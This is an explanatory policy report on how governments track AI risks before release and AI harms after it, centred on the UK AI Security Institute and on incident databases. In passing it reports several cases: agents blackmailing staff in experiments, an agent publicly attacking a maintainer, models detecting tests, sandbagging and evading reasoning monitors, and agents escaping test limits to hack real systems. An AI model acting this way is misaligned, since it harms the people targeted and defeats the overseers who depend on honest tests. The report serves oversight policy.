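# How governments monitor AI risks before deployment and AI harms after it, and how the two are linked

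## Tracking AI risks and tracking AI harms

Governments monitor artificial intelligence at two points. Before a company releases a new system, officials and researchers test what it can do and work out what could go wrong (upstream monitoring). Once people are using it, regulators, courts and the keepers of incident databases collect evidence of the damage it does (downstream monitoring). The same behaviour can appear at both stages, but the evidence looks very different in each.

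AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, are one example. *Agentic misalignment*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2025, describes experiments in which models working inside a simulated company blackmailed people there. Anthropic knew of no real case at the time and thought the exact scenarios unlikely but possible. It ran the experiments to give early warning.

In February 2026 something similar happened to a real person. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He closed a code submission from an agent running on software called OpenClaw, because the project wanted any new code to involve a human who understood the changes. The agent then wrote an angry article about him, according to his account, quoted in the technology blog Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published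 a Hit Piece* (2026). The article accused Shambaugh of discrimination and hypocrisy, and the agent later apologised, according to the Tom's Hardware news report *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*.

The experiment is only a loose match for Shambaugh's case, since a public attack is not blackmail. It showed, eight months earlier, that models could act against people, but not how often they would do so outside a laboratory. Shambaugh's case showed that an agent had done so once, without indicating how many other agents were behaving well or badly that week.

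### Terms

A risk is damage that may happen, with some likelihood and severity, while a harm is damage that has already happened. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* treats risk as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences, so an explosion at a chemical plant is a greater risk if the plant is in a crowded district. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. An accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of injuring 500 people then has the same expected damage, half an injury a year, as one with a 1 in 10 chance of injuring five.

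Tests before release mostly provide evidence of how severe a harm could be, because they show what a model could help someone do. Likelihood depends on users, their motives and the safeguards around them, which are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Records of harm can help estimate likelihood, but only if the amount of use is also known, since ten injuries among ten thousand users is a much higher rate than ten among a billion.

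Deployment means making a model available to users outside the company that built it. Internal use is the developer's own use of the model before or without deployment, including training and testing. The distinction matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped prepare.

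An evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a model can do, where it is vulnerable or what effects it may have. A test of a model's abilities or safeguards before release is called a pre-deployment evaluation, to distinguish it from evaluations that researchers run after release.

"Incident" is the least settled of these terms. The OECD reserves it for events in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal obligations, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to one of these a "hazard". The glossary of Bengio and colleagues is broader, and its "incident reporting" includes failures and misuse that were only potentially harmful, during development as well as deployment. This report uses "incident" for an event in which an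 AI system caused harm or broke a limit set for it, though legislators in different places define the term differently. Even Shambaugh's case is hard to classify, because the OECD recognises damage to reputation as a harm that is hard to quantify but does not name reputation among the harms in its definition.

A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. The designers of a reporting system choose whether to collect near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine case studies from safety-critical industries, lists the degree to which a risk has materialised as one of seven design dimensions. Lawmakers who make reporting compulsory also set a reporting threshold, the severity at which an event must be reported. Standing harm never crosses such a threshold because it builds up across many users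 over time, with no single event to report, as when people gradually lose a skill because a machine now does the task for them.

### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) made an early case for governments to track both AI risks and AI harms. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic. They argued that governments learned about AI mostly by convening experts, which was too slow and haphazard. Deepfake video and facial recognition from firms such as Clearview AI had caught officials off guard, although the underlying techniques had been in research for well over a decade. They compared this with economic policy, where governments rely on regular statistics such as inflation, and said governments had no equivalent for AI.

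Whittlestone and Clark defined measurement as gathering information that reduces expected uncertainty about something, and monitoring as "the process of operationalizing measurement over time". An example of one-off measurement is Gender Shades, a 2018 project that audited commercial facial recognition systems and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM updated its product in response. A year later the US standards agency, NIST, tested more than a hundred systems and found significant demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such results continuously, partly because companies keep updating their products, so a system that met a standard last year may not meet it now.

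They proposed that governments measure the capabilities and impacts of systems already in use, such as their bias and robustness, as well as the development of new capabilities. Officials could follow new capabilities through research papers, benchmark scores (results on standard tests), and the data, money and computing power going into models. Computing power was particularly useful as an early warning. Language models trained with more of it had more potential for benefit and harm, so a government that knew where large training runs were taking place would know which companies were likely to release powerful systems.

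This distinction is similar but not identical to the one between downstream and upstream monitoring. Much of the work Whittlestone and Clark proposed for deployed systems was testing, in which officials would buy systems available to any customer and run them against existing datasets. They explicitly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal work. Governments have since gone further. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests leading systems before their public release.

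Their eight pilot projects show the same mixture. Four looked mainly at research and development:

- analysing publications to see where a country's AI research was strong or weak;
- hosting competitions to measure progress in areas such as industrial robotics;
- funding better assessment methods in commercially important fields;
- tracking which actors controlled the talent, data and computing power.

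Three of the eight projects tracked AI in use. One followed its deployment for particular economic tasks, and another followed its adoption across sectors. The third tracked concrete cases of harm at national level and was the only register of harm among the eight. The remaining project surveyed datasets to find out who was not represented in them.

The early-warning argument assumes that future technologies grow out of capabilities researchers are already working on, and that this work is public enough for officials to follow. I think the premise is half right today.

 

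Computing power still helps identify who is likely to build the next powerful model, but it is less useful for predicting how that model will behave. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge from training. Companies can also improve a model's performance by using more computation when it answers, which figures for training computation do not include.

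Whittlestone and Clark ended with three predictions of what would follow if governments did nothing:

- Private interests would exploit the lack of monitoring to deploy AI that imposed costs on others, and governments would lack the tools to respond.
- The information gap between governments and companies would widen, so that deployments took policymakers by surprise and led to hurried, ill-informed laws.
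- Others would fill the gap, most likely companies funding measurement schemes that suited their commercial interests.

These predictions can't be tested cleanly, because governments did act. The information gap did persist. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out that OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's size, hardware, training computation and dataset when it released the model in 2023, citing competition and safety. The prediction about who would fill the gap looks too narrow. The Institute found venture capitalists publishing an annual survey of the field, but also a Stanford index, a European Commission project and non-profit databases of large models and of incidents. It was more concerned that these efforts were fragile, because some trackers had stopped and several relied on volunteers or on whatever companies chose to disclose.

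### What governments could measure, and with which tools

The Ada Lovelace Institute took over Whittlestone and Clark's definitions and set out five kinds of thing that a government could measure:

- inputs, such as data, hardware, computing power and energy;
- facts about the model and its data, such as who developed it, its architecture and its cost;
- facts about the process, such as the tests and impact assessments a developer carried out;
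- direct outputs and outcomes, such as the number of users, revenue, and documented accidents and misuse;
- externalities, the side effects on others, such as environmental damage, loss of privacy or the wasting away of users' skills.

That list includes both user numbers and accidents, so a government that collected both could calculate the rate of harm per user.

The Institute also sorted regulators' tools by when they operate. Ex ante tools take effect before deployment and include standard documentation for models and datasets, advisory services that several regulators run jointly for start-ups, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Ex post tools take effect afterwards and include inspections and audits, incident reporting, protections and rewards for whistleblowers, and ombudsmen who investigate complaints. The division is imprecise,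 since whistleblowing counts as ex post but an employee can blow the whistle on a model that is still in training.

Each set of tools has weaknesses. Sandboxes let a regulator see a product early, but they reveal little about effects on a whole market. They also typically take at least six months to set up, even in rich countries, and took 18 months in one developing economy. Incident reporting can expose patterns across many events, but companies that fear penalties or bad publicity may under-report, and any change in the reporting rules makes it hard to compare data over time. An ombudsman can get results in a single case. After Sweden's equality ombudsman looked into how a state-owned bank's algorithm scored the credit risk of people over 60, the bank changed its rules. This approach depends on the ombudsman's mandate and on someone being able to examine the algorithm.

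The Institute suggested three immediate pilots: a national repository of AI harms, regular data on the use of computing power, and advance notice to government of large training runs. It cited a survey of 51 experts in which 96% agreed that frontier laboratories should report safety incidents and near misses to the state.

### The two functions compared

| | Upstream monitoring | Downstream monitoring |
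|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What can this system do, and what could go wrong? | What damage has it done, to whom and how often? |
| Raw material | Evaluations, benchmark scores, data on computing power, risk assessments | Incident reports, complaints, lawsuits, news coverage, usage data |
| Who holds the data | Mainly the developer | Developers, organisations using the product, and the people affected |
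| Speed | Can arrive before release | Often arrives months or years after the event |
| Typical error | False alarm | Late discovery |
| Decisions served | Whether to release, with which safeguards, and what to prepare for | Whether to fix, restrict, compensate or legislate |

False alarms about AI risks are hard to recognise. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. If no attack follows, it will be hard to tell whether the safeguards worked or the danger never existed.

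Upstream monitoring also misses problems, so the "false alarm" in the table describes only a tendency. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. Other problems don't show up on standard benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In another study, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

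Harms can be discovered a year or more after they occur. In May 2026 the parents of a 19-year-old man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him to take a dangerous combination of drugs. He had died in May 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). The OECD's public incident monitor has an entry on the lawsuit, *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Advice Allegedly Leads to Fatal Overdose* (2026), dated a year after the death. The entry relies on the parents' allegations, which no court had ruled on at that point.

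Downstream data are also scattered. In health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) makes developers responsible for tracking a product's stability and drift, and adopting organisations responsible for checking its safety in use, but warns that separate data stores may keep anyone from seeing the whole. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for a government system that collects incident reports from both developers and users, which would narrow the information gap with industry. One can then compare real outcomes with the risk analysis done before release, though *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds such practices inconsistent and rarely standardised. There are proposals for linking the two kinds of data.

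The difference in timing leaves officials with what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Officials who act on early tests may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for records of harm, people may already have been hurt.

### Two meanings of "upstream"

In AI policy, "upstream" and "downstream" also commonly describe companies. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "upstream developer" for a company that builds a general-purpose model and "downstream developer" for anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies it. There are thousands of downstream developers, and they can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes without meaning to.

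Writers often mix two senses of "upstream" and "downstream." The Ada Lovelace Institute refers to AI's "downstream impacts" on society and to "downstream applications" built on "upstream" models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "downstream impact assessment" separately from system evaluations, which is closer to the sense used here. In this report, the words refer only to time, with upstream meaning before deployment and downstream meaning after it. A hospital software firm that adapts another company's model and tests the result before selling it is therefore doing upstream monitoring, even though it is downstream in the supply chain.

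## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain first built a system for monitoring AI risks before deployment, and it still has only parts of one for monitoring harms afterwards. The AI Security Institute (AISI; the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before release. No single British body is responsible for counting the harm that AI does once people are using it.

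AISI began with a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They told him that AI's abilities were accelerating, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and Sunak recalled that the pace "was surprising even to them". He announced the institute that November at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The companies that AISI would test had helped make the case for it, and it has depended on their cooperation since.

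### Staff, money and a home in Whitehall

AISI has more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833, which started with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Parliament's earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, whereas AISI has the experts but no law to enforce.

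The latest Budget put another £500 million into a package that covers frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), which announced the funding, gives no separate figure for AISI, so the institute's budget is hard to isolate.

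It is also unclear whether AISI formally belongs to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade or to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Narayan is a minister in both. AISI's website still describes it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), its home before a government reorganisation in 2026, but that looks out of date now that there is a new department. In practice, AISI works close to the centre of government. The Cabinet Office led the announcement of its work in October 2026, and AISI's directors wrote directly to the prime minister in November.

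### Access by invitation

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over. No British law obliges a company to do so, to wait for the results or to act on them. When a company agrees, AISI runs its own tests on the model, sometimes with safeguards switched off so that testers can see its full abilities. The results appear in AISI's publications or in the developer's system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards.

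OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on AISI's tests of alignment and monitorability. Alignment is whether the model behaves as its developer intends, and monitorability is how easily an overseer can detect misbehaviour, for instance by reading the model's written reasoning. AISI also has a cyber team, which tests whether models can break into computer networks.

In 2024 a committee of MPs raised concerns that AISI could not get some developers' models before release. It wanted the next government to name any company that refused access and report the company's reasons, according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*. By the summer of 2026, AISI seemed to be getting this access. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that it was among "only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before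 their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Three months later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised this in the Commons with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On 25 September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

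Access had returned by 12 October, when the government announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". Britain had gained no new legal power in the meantime. The mention of the US Government suggests that British access to American models depends partly on that government, though the Cabinet Office did not explain what the work had involved.

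According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people, and it could resume most evaluation work only around 1 October.

Parliament has also had trouble getting access to AISI. The Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI in July 2026. On 7 September, it complained to AISI's director that nobody had confirmed the request until that week (Business and Trade Committee, 2026).

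### From a test result to a minister

When AISI does get access to a model, its findings can quickly change what ministers tell the people at risk. In the spring of 2026 it tested Mythos and found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any previous model. The science secretary and the security minister repeated that finding in an open letter to business leaders, along with steps firms should take to protect themselves, according to Wiggin's *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses*. But Anthropic, not the government, held Mythos back from general release, and ministers could not have ordered it to do so.

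Some information travels through personal connections. In May 2026 Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor. Someone in both jobs can explain a finding to the prime minister without waiting for a report to pass up through a department. This route is vulnerable to changes in who holds the jobs, and Starmer was out of office two months later.

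### What tests before release can miss

Ministers who rely on these findings need to know how far to trust them, and the most awkward problem is test awareness. A model that detects a test may give the answers evaluators seem to want, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Small inconsistencies, such as implausible data from a simulated tool, can reveal that a scenario is a test.

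OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In AISI's own evaluation, the model suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs, according to Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026).

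To see why that figure matters, suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs in which it believes the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 85% of runs, evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 1.5% of them (15% × 10%). People who use the model in situations it takes to be real would see misbehaviour almost seven times as often. GPT-6.2 Astra may not behave like this, because a model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. To find out, evaluators would have to compare its behaviour in runs where it suspected a test with its behaviour in the others. They would also need to know how often it suspects a test in ordinary use, because if it is just as suspicious there, it may behave the same as it does in evaluations.

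Monitoring before deployment tends to produce false alarms, but a dangerous model may look safe if it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI has responded by supplementing its fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, and by using AI agents to search for misbehaviour. AISI can see most of that evidence only if OpenAI chooses to share it.

Testers also have little time. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report 18 days later, four days before the release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the model also changed during testing. With the outer layer of filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests to help evade biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every such request.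 Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in a backup layer. Pre-release testing is most useful in cases like this, where the company fixes a weakness before the public has the model. But the update left testers only about a week with the new configurations before their report was due.

In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that it disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use with safeguards engaged. Such a test measures how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed or someone stole it.

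Testing before release may also be too late. In October 2026 AISI observed that risks were emerging during development. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before outside testers see it.

### The missing record of harms

Under the division of work planned in 2023, AISI would supply technical evidence to the Central AI Risk Function, a separate government team responsible for assessing AI risks. That team would consider it alongside evidence from other sources.

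In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that much of the evidence from elsewhere did not exist. It warned that DSIT "lacks a central, up-to-date picture" of AI incidents as they emerge. Some regulators would collect some reports, but these were unlikely to capture the new kinds of harm that frontier AI might cause. The Centre wanted the government to learn of such harms through an established reporting process rather than from the news, according to IT Pro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*.

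The Centre thought officials could use incident reports to coordinate the response to a major incident, investigate its root causes and look for early signs of larger harms. It also thought AISI and the Central AI Risk Function could use the reports in their risk assessments, so that records of actual harm would inform the search for future risks.

The Centre feared DSIT would miss incidents including failures of AI in public services, discrimination by general-purpose models, misuse, and harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists. Some of these are close to ongoing harm, and even a good incident system would struggle to detect a chatbot making thousands of lonely people slightly lonelier. The Centre suggested starting with the government's own use of AI, which would be easier. Public bodies already had a standard for disclosing the algorithms they use, the Algorithmic Transparency Reporting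 Standard, which the government could extend to cover incidents, according to UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents*.

Two years later MPs were asking much the same questions. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under test escaped their limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan in September to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought them adequate. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), calls the incident "widely reported", which suggests she learned of it from the news. Ten days after the letter, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators handled some AI harms but none coordinated the overall response, so people could suffer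 harm and get no redress.

Cyberattacks are a partial exception, because organisations report them to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript published by Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Attacks may have multiplied, or victims may have become better at spotting AI's role in them and readier to report it. Ministers lack comparable figures for most other AI harms.

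On 12 October the government said it would consider how operators could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires these organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers also wanted these rules to address loss of control, in which an autonomous system evades human oversight. AISI and the NCSC began working out how to respond to AI agent incidents, which could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

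Including near misses is sensible because an agent's failed attempt to disable a hospital's security system is almost as informative as a successful one. But the plans were tentative. The government said it would "explore" changes and "look at" near misses, and it left the details for discussion with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to report. The choice of bill also limits which incidents the scheme is likely to catch. Rules for hospitals and power companies may reveal a rogue agent in a control room, but they are poorly suited to the AI companions and tutors on the Centre's list.

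By this point the government was describing a different set of bodies from those of 2023. A Prime Minister's AI Taskforce was leading the wider work, and in November Burnham added a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair. The announcements do not make clear whether the Central AI Risk Function still exists, under that name or another.

### Ten gaps, and who should fill them

On 18 November the Commons business committee published the most detailed criticism of these arrangements, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It praised AISI's expertise but pointed out that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It identified ten things that were missing or too weak:

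1. definitions of acceptable harm, and thresholds for risk;
2. legal powers to obtain access to models;
3. independent verification of safety claims;
4. controls on training, containment and internal use before release;
5. evidence of safety before release;
6. mandatory incident reporting;
7. powers to restrict or halt deployment;
8. safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed;
9. liability, and redress for people who suffer harm;
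10. protection for whistleblowers.

Model access, verification, internal controls and pre-release evidence would strengthen monitoring before deployment. Incident reporting and redress apply mainly after it. The power to halt deployment would connect the two stages, because either a worrying test result or a series of injuries could be a reason to use it.

The committee went further on incidents than the government had in October. It wanted reporting to be compulsory. It said that agents had already broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards, and that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that companies would disclose such events. Compulsory reporting was part of a larger programme that included a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

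The committee also described a kind of disagreement that voluntary arrangements cannot resolve. If AISI concludes that a model is too dangerous to release and the developer disagrees, the developer's view prevails.

On the committee's reasoning, a body other than AISI would need the power to overrule the company. The committee stressed that AISI "is not a regulator", and it wanted to protect the voluntary cooperation and access to talent that the institute relies on. It thought a government accountable to Parliament should decide which risks society should accept, with researchers informing those decisions. These points favour a separate regulator, because developers could continue to show AISI unfinished models without showing them to a body that might penalise the developers, and AISI's scientists would not have to defend their findings as enforcement decisions.

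There is a reasonable case for keeping the arrangement voluntary. The committee itself accepts that American and Chinese firms, which are outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could attach conditions to offering a model in Britain, but a company might respond by launching elsewhere first, and AISI would then get access no earlier than anyone else.

Technical practice also changes faster than statute. A law written in 2023 would probably have centred on public release, and AISI has since shifted its attention to what happens inside companies before release. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and would rather develop good practice with companies, which could later inform formal standards. In evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, the government similarly argued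 for building public-sector expertise first and acting quickly where things go wrong, and said that "static forms of regulation" may suit AI badly.

Cooperation can also give testers more access than a legal minimum would. OpenAI gave SecureBio an unreleased variant without biological safeguards, while a company just complying with a law might have sent only the finished product.

These are better reasons for flexibility about what the tests contain than for letting a company decline testing altogether, as reportedly happened in September. Parliament could require developers to give AISI access and let AISI choose the tests. Jurisdiction is the harder objection, and the answer depends on how much the British market is worth to the developers.

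### The letter of 29 November

Eleven days after the committee's report, AISI's directors put its concerns directly to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The letter started from the fact that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and, according to Faisal, cited company figures. OpenAI valued the use of its research agents in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures show how heavily the companies rely on AI, but not how much faster their research goes as a result.

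The directors wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Current techniques had "significant limitations", and there was no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The directors argued that if AI systems take over more of the work of building AI, development may accelerate while people become less able to monitor it. One of AISI's findings about GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that handing the monitoring to AI may not help. Faisal reports that the model missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the written reasoning behind the behaviour. The directors concluded that capabilities "could advance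 faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but said that they remained highly uncertain.

Burnham received the letter on 29 November. The next day he read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and his office published it that afternoon. He told the MPs that humans had to remain in control of AI, and proposed four principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to reach during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027:

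- people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents rapidly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the laboratories;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He also announced the Cabinet committee and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI was to publish details of proposed international standards before the mid-December G20 meeting in Miami.

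The letter seems to have given official scientific backing to a shift that was already under way. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, and told the MPs that his intervention had come from conversations with the laboratories and other leaders as well as from AISI. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, thought the principles echoed the committee's report.

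Some of AISI's caution was lost when others repeated its assessment. In the passage Burnham read out, AISI called it "highly uncertain" how far AI could go in building AI. Burnham then added that the prospect of self-improvement without humans had "come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript shows those words outside the quotation, as his own comment, but The Straits Times attributed them to AISI.

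None of the measures the Prime Minister's Office announced that day gave AISI the power to demand a model. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Byrne pressed him on whether they would cooperate, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been speaking to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had become worried and thought intervention was needed.

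## Incident databases and chatbot harms

Britain and others learn about AI harms from the news. Two prominent public counts of these harms rely mainly on press coverage. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is an open archive run by human editors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor that scans the world's news every day.

### One death in two databases

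Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had reportedly used ChatGPT since late 2024 and allegedly discussed suicide with it from January. The case entered both databases when his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, four and a half months after he died.

The AI Incident Database opened a record that same day, edited by Daniel Atherton. The record, *Incident 1192* (2025), uses "reportedly" or "allegedly" in almost every clause and lists OpenAI only as the alleged developer and deployer. Editors decide whether AI was involved enough for an event to qualify, then attach later coverage to the same record. Incident 1192 now holds eight items, including a statement from OpenAI about its approach to mental health lawsuits. Editors can also group an event with the same causes, harms and system as a "variant" of an earlier one, so the number of incidents in the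 database is not a count of victims.

The OECD's monitor relies on language models for most of this work. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

1. A commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event".
2. Language models sort the AI-related events, about 1,000 a day, into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
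3. The models classify each article in an event separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles.
5. Software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a model decides whether to merge the new event with any of them.

According to that description, the monitor classifies news using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. GPT-4o is also the model in the Raine case, so OpenAI's software may have classified news about itself. The monitor labelled the lawsuit an AI incident, which shows no obvious bias in OpenAI's favour.

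A more visible problem is double counting. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to end up as separate events. Raine's death has at least three entries, and apparently four:

- 27 August 2025, on the lawsuit: the OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025).
- 30 August 2025, on a teenager who was apparently Raine, together with a murder-suicide in Connecticut: the OECD's *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths Through Harmful Reinforcement* (2025). The Connecticut deaths already had their own entry from the day before, the OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Paranoia Leading to Connecticut Murder-Suicide* (2025).
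- 25 November 2025, on OpenAI's defence in court: the OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025).
- 20 April 2026, on his mother's campaign for a new law: the OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026).

The labels are also inconsistent. Most of the November articles about OpenAI's defence are labelled as reports of an incident, but a few near-identical ones are labelled "complementary information" because they focus on the company's denial. An article about Christmas advertising is in the same group. In August 2025 the summary described the parents as "alleging" that ChatGPT had contributed to the death. By April 2026 it presented ChatGPT's encouragement of self-harm as fact, although OpenAI had denied responsibility in between.

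The OECD calls an event an incident if harm has happened and a hazard if harm is only plausible. Entries for 1 December 2026 in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* show that the monitor's models do not always apply this distinction well. The monitor lists a warning from Denmark's central bank about AI-driven cyber risks as a hazard. It lists a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network as an incident, treating unauthorised access as a realised harm even though nobody owned or used the network. It also merged the test with a real breach of Canadian government systems, which has its own entry as well. Fake romantic photos of two South Korean actors count as an incident because of the damage to their reputations, the kind of harm that made Shambaugh's case hard to classify.

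"Hazard" can have an even broader meaning. In the OECD's *U.S. Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Model Disrupt South Korea's Cybersecurity Collaboration*, it refers to the danger that South Korean organisations will lose access to an AI system.

### Why a rising count need not mean a rising rate

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index. The yearly figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's monitor records many more incidents, with a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026. By 1 December 2026 it held about 19,533 incidents and hazards.

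Some of the rise comes from journalists and editors searching more thoroughly for incidents. TIME attributes part of it to growing media coverage. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 109 records added to the database between February and April 2026. Many concern older events, including deepfake health adverts from 2024 in Croatia and Bulgaria, which he found by searching Balkan news sources. The totals for past years therefore keep changing. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) treats its data as a measure of press attention and tracks how coverage moves between 14 themes.

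People also use AI more. If use doubled between 2024 and 2025 while incidents rose by 55%, incidents per use would have fallen by about 22%. If use grew by only a quarter, the rate would have risen by 24%. Nobody outside the companies has the figures to tell which scenario is closer to the truth.

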